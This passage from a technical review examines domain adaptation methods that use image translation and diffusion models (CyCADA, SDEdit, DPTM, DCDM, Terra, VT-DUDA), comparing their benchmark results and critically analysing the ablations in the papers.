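Hoffman and colleagues saw the same failure in images when they translated photographs of house numbers (SVHN) into MNIST style. Without the semantic loss, training diverged, often with random label flips. The model turned some house numbers into convincing handwritten digits of the wrong class, then back into the correct originals. With the semantic loss but no cycle loss, some labels still flipped, because $f_S$ makes mistakes on the new style. A classifier trained only on SVHN gets 67.1% of MNIST digits right.

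Translation was enough for a small shift. When the source was USPS, another set of handwritten digits, training on translated images raised accuracy on MNIST from 69.6% to 96.4%. With SVHN as the source, translated images alone gave only 70.3%, and nearly all of the rise to 90.4% came from aligning features afterwards.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. The source was frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and the target was Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes. Pixel accuracy rose from 54.0% to 83.6%, close to the 93.1% of a network trained on labelled target images. The other common score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to that class,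 then averages over classes, so bicycles count as much as road. mIoU rose only from 17.9 to 35.4, against 60.3 for the target-trained network, closing about 40% of the gap. These runs left out the semantic loss because the networks would not fit in memory together.

Like feature alignment, the adversarial loss causes errors when class proportions differ between domains, because it is minimized only when each class makes up the same share of the translated images as of the target images. On VisDA-2017, a translator that matched the photographs perfectly would have to turn some images of other objects into cars, and those images would keep their old labels. The cycle and semantic losses penalize such changes, so the final result is a compromise between them and the adversarial loss.

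Hoffman and colleagues did not measure such changes, but they noticed that their translator tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the game images, presumably because the real frames show the bonnet of the camera car. They took this as a sign that the translation was working. The ornament does no harm to road labels, but the same mechanism could add a pedestrian where the labels mark pavement.

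### Turning an image back into noise

Diffusion models offer a way to edit images without training a translator against a discriminator. The usual sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so the same starting noise can lead to many images. The DDIM sampler (denoising diffusion implicit model) leaves the fresh noise out. At each step it estimates the clean image from the predicted noise, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower level. Each starting noise then leads to exactly one image, and running the procedure backwards finds the noise that would produce a given image. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, use this backward step, which in the notation of the earlier formulas is

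$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1} + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-1}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c).$$

For example, if $\bar\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in one step, the new array is 0.89 times the old one plus 0.14 times the predicted noise. Reversing the step exactly would require the noise prediction for $z_t$, which is not yet known, so the formula uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. The error is small when the noise levels are close together, but it accumulates, especially with few steps.

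To turn a labelled source image into a target-style one, the procedure is:

1. The encoder compresses the source image into an array $z_0$.
2. DDIM inversion carries $z_0$ up to $z_T$, under a condition that describes the source, such as the prompt "a product photo of a mug".
3. The DDIM sampler runs from $z_T$ back down under target conditions, such as the prompt "a webcam photo of a mug", often with an adapter that supplies the target appearance.
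4. The decoder turns the result into pixels, and the new image inherits the label "mug".

If step 3 used the source condition again, it would return nearly the original image, because $z_T$ encodes the whole image, including the mug's position and shape. The target condition changes the predicted noise a little at every step, so the result moves towards what the model associates with webcam pictures while keeping much of the layout. Sampling from random noise discards the layout and leaves only the prompt to determine the class.

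Samplers usually strengthen the condition with classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise once with the condition $c$ and once with an empty prompt, written $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives a stronger target style but moves the image further from the original. CyCADA has a semantic loss that compares the class before and after the change, but this procedure has no such loss. Only the word "mug" in both prompts and the layout stored in $z_T$ help keep the label correct.

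### How much noise to add

A simpler alternative, SDEdit, skips the inversion. It uses the one-line noising formula to add random noise to the source image up to some intermediate level $t_0$, then denoises from there under the target conditions. This saves the network evaluations that inversion needs, and different random noise gives different versions of the same image. However, the noise erases information that an exact inversion would keep.

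The noise level $t_0$ controls the tradeoff between matching the target's appearance and keeping the labels correct. With almost no noise, the output is the source image and the gap to the target is as wide as before. With full noise, almost nothing of the source image is left and the label depends entirely on the prompt. The bound from the previous section gives a rough way to compare the levels in between. Wrong labels count twice in it, so adding noise lowers the bound only if the half-distance to the target falls by more than two points for every extra 1% of images that lose their class.

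Adding noise to an image erases edges and texture before broad areas of colour and light. Suppose $\bar\alpha_{t_0}$ is about 0.22, so the mixture is 0.47 times the image plus 0.88 times the noise. At a single pixel, the noise is nearly twice as strong as the image. Averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels shrinks the noise eightfold to 0.11, but an evenly coloured patch of the image keeps its 0.47. The patch's colour therefore survives at a noise level that hides edges and texture.

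Huang and colleagues treat coarse structure as mostly a property of the domain and fine structure as mostly a property of the class. If they are right, adding moderate noise to a source image, such as an Amazon photograph, keeps the white studio background and removes the details that distinguish a printer from a projector, which is the opposite of what the edit needs to do. Editing a target image avoids the style problem because its coarse structure already has the right style.

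In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Domain-Adaptive Diffusion*, Peng, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested partial noising on features instead of images. Their DAD module sits after the first convolution stage of a ResNet. It adds $k$ steps of noise to a source image's features, then removes $k$ steps with a denoiser trained on target features, so the features move closer to the target as $k$ grows. The classifier trains on the result with the source labels, as $k$ rises from 1 to 600 with 20 batches at each level. Under their noise schedule, the features keep about 92% of their original amplitude after 100 steps, 47% after 300 and 5% after 600.

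By the end, so little of the source remains that its labels are hard to justify. Peng and colleagues address this by training the denoiser and the classifier in turn. The classifier, already trained on all lower noise levels, provides a loss that keeps the features at the next level recognisable as their source class. The classifier then trains on those features, which the denoiser supplies. This resembles CyCADA's semantic loss, but the classifier that checks the labels only has to handle a small change at each step.

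Changing features gradually greatly improved accuracy in the DAD experiments. On VisDA-2017, a source-only network scored 49.4%. Going straight to 600 steps, without the alternating training, gave 71.8%, and passing through every level gave 85.4%. Alternating training added 4.6 points to the gradual version and only 0.4 to the direct one. Training first on lightly changed features with safe labels therefore seems to help a classifier use heavily changed ones. The gradual version also trains on a much greater variety of features, which may explain part of the difference. DAD produces no images, so nobody can check its output for lost objects, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend for translated images, or pass it to a different downstream learner.

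### Edits that must preserve every pixel's label

An image of a mug keeps its class label if editing moves the mug or changes its shape a little, but in segmentation a shift of a few pixels puts the road label on the kerb. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2025) addresses a stricter problem than UDA, because the method gets no target images, only a description such as "rainy". The method, SDGPA, edits Cityscapes images with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that takes an image and a written instruction, and reuses the original labels for the edited images.

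The editing model preserves layout best at the resolution it trained on, so SDGPA edits wide street scenes in patches. It shrinks each image until the shorter side matches that resolution, cuts it into non-overlapping squares, edits each with an instruction such as "Make it rain", and joins them again. SDGPA also makes a second set of images in which it edits only one randomly placed patch and pastes it back. The segmentation network trains first on real and partly edited images, then on partly and fully edited ones, so both stages include real pixels with exact labels.

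The table gives mIoU on real target images. DAFormer, a strong UDA method, uses unlabelled target images, which SDGPA does without.

| Target | Source only | SDGPA | DAFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20.7 | 26.9 | 30.3 |
| Snow | 40.8 | 47.4 | 44.5 |
| Rain | 39.4 | 48.6 | 41.0 |
| Fog | 54.5 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Video game | 40.1 | 43.4 | 47.9 |

SDGPA improves results on every target and beats DAFormer in snow and rain. It does worse than DAFormer at night and on game images, where Luo and colleagues suspect that a few words cannot capture what the target looks like. They report that edited images still differ considerably from real target images. They did not measure this gap as a distance, but their training results also suggest that it remains. A network trained on real source images and then fine-tuned on edited images alone always did worse on the target than one trained on both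 together. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Office-Home, where generated images helped only when used with real ones.

Some of the loss comes from edited images that no longer match their labels. In one run on snow, the score for traffic lights rose from 50.5 to 58.1 and for cars from 60.9 to 71.6, but bicycles fell from 41.5 to 34.0, motorcycles from 28.5 to 21.1, and riders from 2.8 to 0.2. Luo and colleagues found that the editing model blurs or alters some objects and sometimes removes small ones. It also badly changes the layout of a few patches and leaves a few others almost unedited.

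InstructPix2Pix has two guidance scales, one for the instruction and one for the original image, which together do what noise strength does in SDEdit. Luo and colleagues set them for each target by looking at sample images. Snow needed the lowest image scale, 1.1 against 1.7 to 2.0 for the other targets, which let the edits depart further from the original. Long training also hurt most on snow, where the score was 48.4 when the second stage stopped after 31 epochs (passes through the data) and 46.6 after 100, as expected if the network was starting to memorise wrong pixel labels.

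### Editing target images when the source is unavailable

In source-free adaptation, the source images are private or lost, and only the classifier trained on them remains. There are no source images to translate, but the unlabelled target images already have the right appearance and lack only reliable labels. DPTM, a method by Huang and colleagues, changes the content of a target image to fit a label, whereas CyCADA and SDGPA change an image's style and try to keep its content.

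DPTM first runs the source classifier on every target image and measures the entropy of its prediction. Images with entropy of at most 0.01, which means a probability well over 99% for one class, form a trusted set and keep their pseudo-labels. For the rest, DPTM ignores the prediction and assigns new labels in rotation, so that each class gets the same number of images. An unclear picture of a mug may receive the label "curtains", and Stable Diffusion is then used to turn it into curtains.

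DPTM separates coarse from fine structure both when it builds the starting noise and during denoising. For the starting noise, it combines the coarse structure of the target image with the fine structure of random noise, then adds noise up to the highest level. This removes most of the mug's outline but keeps some of the photograph's colours and lighting. During denoising, each step lowers the noise by one level with strong guidance towards "curtains" ($\gamma = 5.5$), then raises it again by DDIM inversion with no extra guidance ($\gamma = 0$). The first move pushes harder towards the class than the second pulls back, so a little more "curtains" stays in the array each time. DPTM keeps only the fine structure of the result, replaces the coarse structure with that of the original target image at the same noise level, and continues denoising.

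The classifier trains on the trusted and edited images, then sorts the target images again. After ten rounds, most target images are in the trusted set. On Office-Home, average accuracy was 62.2% for the source classifier, 72.3% after one round, 87.0% after five and 91.2% after ten. The best competing source-free method in the comparison reached 81.1%. DPTM scored 95.8% on Office-31 and 97.6% on VisDA-2017.

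It is hard to tell how much the edited images contribute to this. Huang and colleagues ran four of the Office-Home tasks with every target image treated as untrusted, so the classifier trained only on edited images. Average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 70.0% in one round, then fell to 69.4% by the fifth, while the full method reached 86.9% on the same tasks. They attribute the lack of further improvement to a lasting difference between synthetic and real images. Most of the later gain therefore depends on the growing set of real target images with pseudo-labels.

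The training also includes batch nuclear-norm maximisation, an existing UDA loss that favours confident and varied predictions. The ablation has no version that keeps the trusted images and this loss but leaves out the edited images, so it cannot separate the value of editing from that of ordinary self-training. Removing any one of the edit's three components lowered the Office-Home average by 9 to 11 points. When DPTM edited each untrusted image towards its original pseudo-label instead of a newly assigned one, the average on the four tasks fell from 91.3% to about 86%.

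The result is also sensitive to the entropy threshold. Office-Home accuracy was 80.7% at a threshold of 0.001, 86.7% at 0.005 and 91.2% at 0.01, and the main results use the best of these three values. Without target labels, a user would not know which to pick. On two other datasets, though, Huang and colleagues chose the settings by a score that needs no labels and still beat the competing methods. It is also unclear which network they used for Office-Home. The main text gives ResNet-50, but an appendix appears to give ResNet-101 for every dataset, which would make the comparison with ResNet-50 methods uneven.

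Chopra and colleagues did the opposite with DM-SFDA, which recreates the missing source images. Their pipeline first selects target images with confident and stable pseudo-labels and fine-tunes a text-to-image model on them, learning a new "word" for each class. It then adjusts the model further so that its images resemble the source domain. With no source images to compare against, the pipeline relies only on the source classifier, favouring images that the classifier labels with high confidence and whose activations match the averages and variances stored during source training. The source classifier labels the generated images, and a UDA method then uses them as an ordinary source domain.

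At best, this returns the problem to where UDA starts, and the Office-31 results fit that description. Three existing UDA methods scored 90.1%, 90.2% and 90.7% with the generated source images, compared with published results of 91.4%, 91.8% and 91.2% with real ones, so the generated images were nearly as useful. DM-SFDA reached 93.7% only when Chopra and colleagues also generated images between the two domains by varying the strength of the adapters. The pipeline depends heavily on its first step, the selection of pseudo-labels. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1%, slightly below that of a ResNet-50 with no adaptation.

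DAD, DM-SFDA and DPTM start from different source-only accuracies, so their final accuracies are not directly comparable. Each cell below gives the source-only accuracy in the method's own paper, followed by the accuracy after adaptation.

| Method | Source images used in adaptation | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | Yes | 76.1 → 92.8 | 46.1 → 74.4 | 49.4 → 90.0 |
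| DM-SFDA | No | 76.1 → 93.7 | 46.1 → 79.5 | 52.4 → 90.0 |
| DPTM | No | 80.7 → 95.8 | 62.2 → 91.2 | 61.6 → 97.6 |

Chopra and colleagues report a VisDA-2017 average of 86.3%, but their twelve per-class figures average 90.0%. On Office-Home, DPTM's source classifier scores 16 points higher than the baseline in the other two papers, so part of DPTM's lead existed before any editing.

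## Training a diffusion model on the target images

A diffusion model can also learn what the whole target domain looks like and generate new images from random noise. These images don't keep the layout or background of a source image, and the researcher can choose how many to make of each class. The drawback is that the model has to learn each class from a classifier's pseudo-labels.

### The Target Sampler

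Zhang and colleagues built the Diffusion-based Target Sampler in 2023. For the task from Amazon to Webcam, it works like this:

1. Train an ordinary UDA classifier, such as ELS, on the labelled Amazon pictures and the unlabelled webcam pictures.
2. Run the classifier on every webcam picture and store its prediction as a pseudo-label.
3. Take a class-conditional diffusion model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on the webcam pictures, with the pseudo-labels as the class input.
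4. Sample 200 images for each of the 31 classes, and label each image with the class requested.
5. Add these 6,200 images to the 2,817 Amazon pictures.
6. Train a new classifier with the UDA method, using the augmented source as labelled data and the webcam pictures as unlabelled data.

Pretraining is needed because an average webcam class has only 26 images. Zhang and colleagues say pretraining speeds up convergence and reduces the number of target images needed. They generate the images with DPM-Solver++, a newer fast sampler.

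The real Amazon pictures stay in the training set because their labels are reliable. On Office-Home, training on generated images alone gave slightly lower average accuracy than plain ELS, but the difference varied considerably by task. With Clipart as the source, generated images alone did better than plain ELS, reaching 80.1% against 77.2% on Product and 79.6% against 76.7% on Real-World. With Real-World as the source, they did worse, reaching 60.8% against 63.9% on Clipart and 72.9% against 75.6% on Art.

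Pseudo-label accuracy alone cannot explain this, since it was nearly the same for Clipart to Real-World (76.7%) and Real-World to Art (75.6%). The usefulness of the discarded source images seems to matter too. Drawings are a poor guide to photographs, so losing them does little harm, while real photographs are harder to replace. Even so, using both source and generated images beat using generated images alone on all twelve tasks.

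Zhang and colleagues also tried initializing the final classifier with the first one's weights. This converged faster but averaged 73.1% on Office-Home, compared with 73.6% for training from scratch, possibly because the first classifier already fits its own mistakes.

### DCDM: two domains and a guide

The domain-guided conditional diffusion model (DCDM), from an overlapping team, changes how the generator trains and how it samples. The generator trains on source and target images together, with true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target. When adapting from Amazon to DSLR, this gives it 3,315 training images instead of 498. Zhang and colleagues argue that more data makes better images and that the true labels offset some of the noise in the pseudo-labels.

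The label enters through adaptive group normalisation. At many points in the network, this layer standardises the activations $h$ and then rescales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the class and the noise level:

$$\text{AdaGN}(h,y,t) = a(y,t)\,\text{GroupNorm}(h) + b(y,t).$$

With only this control, a request for "mug" could produce a studio mug or a webcam mug, because the label does not specify a domain. DCDM therefore trains a second network, a domain classifier $\phi$, to tell source images from target images. The classifier has to work on partly denoised images during sampling, so it trains on images with noise added at every level. At each sampling step, DCDM replaces the predicted noise with

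$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t,t,y) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(d_T\mid x_t,t),$$

where $d_T$ stands for "target domain" and $s$ is the scale factor. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that most increases the classifier's probability that the image is from the target. The sampler removes predicted noise from the image, so subtracting the gradient from the noise moves the image in that direction. The push is strongest on images that look like the source. If the classifier already gives the target a probability of 99%, the gradient is only a hundredth as strong as the gradient of the classifier's raw score.

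The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Dividing the predicted noise by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives an estimate of the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, and for labelled target images this gradient splits in two:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y,d_T) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y) + \nabla_x\log p(d_T\mid x).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first part and the domain classifier the second. Zhang and colleagues derive this split by assuming that class and domain are independent, but it actually requires that an image's class give no further information about its domain once the image is known. That is reasonable for a clean image but doubtful for a very noisy one, whose class is still unclear. On VisDA-2017, where cars are much more common in the target than in the source, a domain classifier can learn to treat a car-like shape as evidence that an image is from the target. Guidance could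 then make a requested truck look more like a car. Zhang and colleagues report no test for this.

The scale factor $s$ sets how strongly the domain classifier influences sampling. The sampler favours images roughly in proportion to $p(x\mid y)\,p(d_T\mid x)^s$. Suppose two images of mugs are equally plausible, but the classifier gives them target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With $s=0$ they are equally likely, with $s=1$ the first is 1.5 times as likely, and with $s=3$ it is 3.4 times as likely. As with the weight in classifier-free guidance, a large $s$ makes the images more certain to have the target style but less varied. Zhang and colleagues list image sizes and learning rates among their settings but not the value of $s$.

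### What each part contributes

The ablations use ELS on Office-31. The 2023 preprint by Zhang and colleagues includes two variants that the published version leaves out. Every variant also uses the unlabelled target images in the adaptation loss.

| Labelled training data for the final classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real source images (plain ELS) | 90.21% |
| Real source and pseudo-labelled target images | 90.57% |
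| Real source and images from a generator trained on the target alone, without guidance | 91.06% |
| Images from the full DCDM generator, no real source | 91.50% |
| Real source and images from the full DCDM generator | 91.80% |

Zhang and colleagues credit the rise in accuracy from 91.06% to 91.80% to domain guidance. But the weaker variant also trains its generator without source images, so the rise could come from guidance, extra data or both. More than half of it comes from one task, Amazon to Webcam, which rose from 94.48% to 96.90%.

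Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference on that task with backpacks. The webcam pictures show only dark backpacks, and a generator trained on them alone draws only black and grey ones. DCDM draws backpacks in many colours, which it presumably learned from the Amazon images. Coloured backpacks are less like the real webcam pictures, so if they help, they do so by adding variety rather than by matching the target more closely.

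For the reverse task, Zhang and colleagues report that DCDM raised accuracy on backpacks from 96.74% to 97.83%. No class in Office-31 has more than 100 images, so these percentages must correspond to 89 and 90 correct out of 92, a difference of one image.

DCDM clearly outperforms the Target Sampler only on Office-31, the smallest of the three benchmarks. With ELS, DCDM scored 91.8% there and the Target Sampler 91.0%. Both scored 73.6% on Office-Home, and on VisDA-2017 DCDM scored 86.3% and the Target Sampler 86.1%. This pattern is what one would expect if DCDM's additions help mainly by giving the generator more images to learn from.

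Another experiment varied how DCDM controls class and domain. Each can be set by an input to the diffusion model (a condition) or by the gradient of a separate classifier (guidance).

| Class control | Domain control | Average accuracy on Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Condition | 91.50% |
| Condition | Guidance | 91.80% |
| Guidance | Condition | 88.62% |
| Guidance | Guidance | 86.10% |

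How DCDM controls the domain makes little difference to accuracy. The 0.3-point difference is no larger than the changes that come from generating more or fewer images, and the tables don't report variation between repeated runs. The class, however, has to be given to the diffusion model as a condition. With class guidance instead, accuracy falls below the 90.21% of plain ELS, so adding the generated images does harm. Some of the images generated as backpacks with class guidance did not show backpacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a classifier for 31 classes, some with very few pictures, is too weak to steer the sampler, while telling two domains apart is much easier.

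To test whether target style matters, Zhang and colleagues trained on images generated for the wrong target. On Art to Clipart, using images made for Product lowered accuracy from 57.79% to 54.00%. On Art to Product, using images made for Clipart lowered it from 77.65% to 68.69%. Extra labelled images therefore do not help by themselves. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to distance from the target distribution, but wrong labels could also contribute, at least to the larger drop, because about 42% of the pseudo-labels used to train the Clipart generator were wrong, compared with 22% for Product.

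### How many images to generate

Both methods generate 200 images per class on Office-31 and Office-Home and 2,000 on VisDA-2017. Zhang and colleagues chose these numbers to balance accuracy against sampling time. For DCDM with ELS, the averages on the two smaller benchmarks were:

| Generated images per class | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.21% | 71.84% |
| 50 | 91.54% | 72.65% |
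| 200 | 91.80% | 73.64% |
| 800 | 91.88% | 74.13% |
| 1,600 | 91.71% | 74.21% |

On Office-31, the first 50 images per class bring most of the gain. Office-Home improves more slowly. (The Target Sampler's results for Office-Home are identical for 50 and 100 images on all twelve tasks, which looks like a copying error.)

VisDA-2017 needs more generated images per class because its source dataset is so large. At 200 per class, they would make up under 2% of the labelled data. Accuracy rose from 83.40% with no generated images to 84.23% with 500 per class, 86.29% with 2,000 and 87.15% with 8,000. It fell to 86.87% with 16,000, when generated images outnumbered the renderings.

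The decline is clearer on miniDomainNet, a benchmark of 126 classes in four domains (clipart, paintings, photographs and sketches). ELS alone averaged 60.09%. Adding 800 generated images per class raised this to 64.12%, but adding 1,600 raised it to only 63.26%, and three of the twelve tasks scored lower than with ELS alone. Each domain has about 280 real images per class, so at 1,600 the generated labels outnumber the true ones by nearly six to one. About 40% of the pseudo-labels used to generate the images were wrong, and the correct source labels may have been too few to make up for these errors.

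### Following one wrong pseudo-label

For example, ELS classifies 95.78% of the DSLR pictures correctly on the Amazon-to-DSLR task, so about 21 of the 498 get a wrong pseudo-label. Suppose one of them is a printer, photographed at an angle that makes it look like a projector, and ELS labels it "projector". The generator then has 17 training pictures for that class, the 16 real projectors and the printer.

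Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, worked out what a class-conditional diffusion model learns from such data. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, the model learns a mixture of the classes. With $\hat y$ for the pseudo-label, the mixture here is

$$p(x\mid \hat y=\text{projector}) = \tfrac{16}{17}\,p(x\mid\text{projector}) + \tfrac{1}{17}\,p(x\mid\text{printer}).$$

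Na and colleagues also show how the mixing happens during sampling. At every noise level, the model's output is a weighted average of the outputs it would give for a true projector and for a true printer. At high noise, the weights are close to 16/17 and 1/17 for almost any input. As the noise falls and a shape emerges, one weight approaches 1, so most samples end as one object or the other. However, Na and colleagues find that the mismatch also lowers image quality.

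About one in 17 images generated under the label "projector" shows a printer, so a request for 200 yields about 12 mislabelled printers. Pseudo-label errors are also less random than the theory assumes. The generator's training set has only one printer under that label, the misread one, so the 12 images will probably be variations on it. The final classifier trains on them and is then tested on the original DSLR pictures, including the misread printer. But it also trains on about 90 correctly labelled Amazon printers and 200 images generated under the label "printer", nearly all of which show printers.

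DCDM adds about 91 Amazon projectors to the class, so the misread printer is one of 108 training pictures. But the guidance steers the sampler away from Amazon-style images and towards DSLR-style ones, and the printer is a DSLR picture. With $s=1$ and a perfect generator and domain classifier, the share of printers among the generated images would return to 1 in 17. Source labels can help only because real networks are imperfect and carry what they learn about Amazon projectors over to DSLR ones.

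Errors are far more common on VisDA-2017, where ELS labels only 57.4% of the truck photographs as trucks. Adding DCDM's images raised this to 59.7%. With SSRT, the transformer method, truck accuracy rose from 43.1% to 52.2% while car accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.0%. The images seem to have partly moved the boundary between similar classes, which raises the average accuracy over classes even if the classifier misclassifies many cars.

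On DomainNet, the larger benchmark from which miniDomainNet was drawn, the share of wrong pseudo-labels does not by itself predict whether adding DCDM helps. With Clipart as the source and Quickdraw (simple line drawings) as the target, SSRT alone was right on 19.4% of images, and adding DCDM raised accuracy to 32.9%. With Quickdraw as the source and photographs as the target, SSRT alone reached 37.6%, but adding DCDM cut accuracy to 27.6%. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the drop. The pattern of errors may matter as much as their number. Correct images can still dominate under each label if the mistakes for a class are scattered over many others, but not if the mistakes all fall under one label.

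Related work without a domain shift also found gains from poor pseudo-labels. In *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels*, You, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran the same loop of classifier, generator and new classifier on ImageNet, with most images unlabelled. With one true label per class, the loop raised accuracy by 2.8 points to 59.0%. With labels for 1% of the images, it added only 0.8 points and reached 80.2%. The gain was larger where the classifier was much worse, although You, Zhong and colleagues stress that the generator needs pseudo-labels with relatively little noise. However, their generator trained on over a million images, and the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution.

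A natural remedy for wrong pseudo-labels is to train the generator only on images with confident ones. Luo and colleagues' NOCDDA does this and also changes the starting noise. A finite number of noising steps leaves a faint trace of the image, so they argue that starting from standard Gaussian noise tends to produce images that confuse classes. NOCDDA instead computes the mean and covariance of the fully noised images of each class and starts sampling from a Gaussian with those statistics. However, a printer image with a confident but wrong label still passes the filter, and images with confident labels are often scarce.

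The other drawback is the extra training, sampling and storage, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The pseudo-labels tie each generator to one source, one target and one UDA method, so the twelve tasks of Office-Home need twelve generators for ELS and another twelve for MCC. In *Revisiting Diffusion Fine-Tuning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) criticise this repetition because each new generator relearns the same source classes. Their method, MUSE, fine-tunes one text-to-image model for several targets at once. It learns the classes only from source images, with prompts such as "a mug", and gives every target image the same prompt, "an image". The generator trains without pseudo-labels, so the misread printer could affect the style of the generated projectors but would not be labelled as a projector.

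## Adapting a pretrained text-to-image model

MUSE is one of several methods from 2024 to 2026 that avoid pseudo-labels. They start from a large text-to-image model, whose pretraining already covers mugs and staplers, and use the target images only to teach it a style. The usual starting point is Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a latent diffusion model, which these methods run on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The procedure is:

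1. Freeze the model and attach an adapter that has two settings, one for the source and one for the target.
2. Train the source setting on labelled source images, each with a prompt that names its class, such as "a bed".
3. Train the target setting on unlabelled target images, all with the same prompt, "an image".
4. To make a labelled target-style image, use the prompt "a bed" with the target setting.

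The combination in step 4 never occurs in training, because the target setting is used there only with the prompt "an image". The method therefore works only if the target setting has learned appearance and little about particular objects. Inherited labels can be wrong even without pseudo-labels, for instance if the change of style distorts the object.

### Terra: one adapter with two settings

A plain LoRA adapter has a single setting, so two domains would normally need two adapters. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Time-Varying LoRA* (2024), put a small square matrix between the two thin ones and made it depend on a number $t$:

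$$y(t) = W_0x + W_{\text{up}}\,K(t)\,W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad K(t) = I + t\,W_{\text{mid}} .$$

This adapter is called Terra. Training on source images uses $t=0$, which makes $K$ the identity matrix and Terra an ordinary LoRA adapter. Training on target images uses $t=1$, which brings in $W_{\text{mid}}$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank-8 adapter, $W_{\text{mid}}$ adds only 64 parameters to the adapter's 16,000.

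Zhuang and colleagues prove that a Terra adapter of high enough rank can reproduce any two LoRA adapters, one at $t=0$ and the other at $t=1$. The rank it needs is at most the sum of the two ranks, and it is lower when the two adapters change the weights in overlapping directions. Terra saves parameters only when they overlap. Two rank-8 adapters for the matrix above have 32,000 parameters. A Terra adapter that reproduces both at rank 12 has 24,144, but one that needs rank 16 has 32,256, slightly more than the pair. Adapters for two domains with the same classes probably overlap a good deal, though this does not follow from the theorem.

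Training on source images links the class names to the right objects. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of "mouse", which usually means the animal but in some datasets means the computer accessory. A model trained on source images from such a dataset with the prompt "a mouse" should generate the accessory.

After training, Terra produces labelled images either by starting from random noise with a prompt such as "a mug" and $t=1$, or by translating a labelled source image, using DDIM inversion at $t=0$ and sampling at $t=1$. The classifier trains on both sets. Terra replaces the real source images with their translated versions, which should lie closer to the target, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the real ones in the training set for DCDM. Values of $t$ between 0 and 1 give intermediate styles, which Zhuang and colleagues use for morphing between images and for training classifiers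 for unseen domains, but their UDA method uses only the two endpoints.

Terra's two settings share $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$, so training on each target image, with its uninformative prompt, also changes the matrices that store what the adapter learned about mugs from the labelled source. Training the middle matrix at a much higher learning rate, a hundred times higher in the two later methods, partly remedies this, presumably because that matrix then absorbs most of what is specific to the target.

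### VT-DUDA: describing each source picture

With text prompts alone, every source picture of a bed trains under the same two words. VT-DUDA, which Qi and colleagues published in June 2026, also gives the model a short description of the particular picture. A small image network (ResNet-18) reduces the picture to ten numbers, and ten separate small networks each turn one number into a vector of the same length as a text vector. These ten visual tokens, written $U$, follow the text vectors $e(p)$ in the sequence that cross-attention reads:

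$$S = \big[\,e(p)\,;\ \kappa\,U\,\big].$$

The factor $\kappa$ sets the strength of the tokens and is 1 by default. The image network trains alongside the adapter and has no loss of its own beyond the usual denoising loss. The adapter has the same form as Terra's, with rank 32 and with $t$ replaced by a switch $\sigma$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\Delta W^{(\sigma)} = W_{\text{up}}\,(I+\sigma\,\Omega)^{\top}\,W_{\text{down}} .$$

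Each training step uses eight source pictures, each with a class prompt and its own tokens, and eight target pictures, each with the prompt "an image" and its own tokens. To generate a picture of a bed, VT-DUDA runs the target setting with the prompt "a bed" and the tokens from a labelled source picture of a bed. The target setting therefore trains with tokens from target pictures but generates with tokens from source pictures, which is a further mismatch. The tokens could carry some of the source style into the generated picture, although ten numbers can't hold much of it.

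Qi and colleagues tested the tokens on two Office-Home tasks, with ELS as the downstream learner. Each variant generated 50 images per class from noise, without translated source images. The table gives accuracy on the target domain.

| Conditioning of the generator | Art to Clipart | Clipart to Real-World |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images (plain ELS) | 57.79% | 76.43% |
| Text prompt only | 57.12% | 78.23% |
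| Text and one visual token | 58.68% | 80.98% |
| Text and that token repeated ten times | 57.26% | 79.31% |
| Text and ten tokens, but none for target images in training | 56.82% | 78.69% |
| Text and ten different tokens (VT-DUDA) | 59.24% | 83.30% |

On Art to Clipart, text prompts alone scored 0.67 points below plain ELS, a gap smaller than plain ELS's standard deviation of 0.83 points over three runs. The full method gained only 1.45 points. An oracle classifier agreed with the inherited labels on only 54% of the full method's images for this task, compared with 83% on Clipart to Real-World, where the tokens added five points to the text-only result.

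Repeating one token ten times does worse than using it once, so the benefit does not come from a longer sequence. The tokens help only if the target setting has trained with them. In a separate test on Clipart to Real-World, five tokens worked as well as ten, but 50 tokens reduced accuracy to 80.10%.

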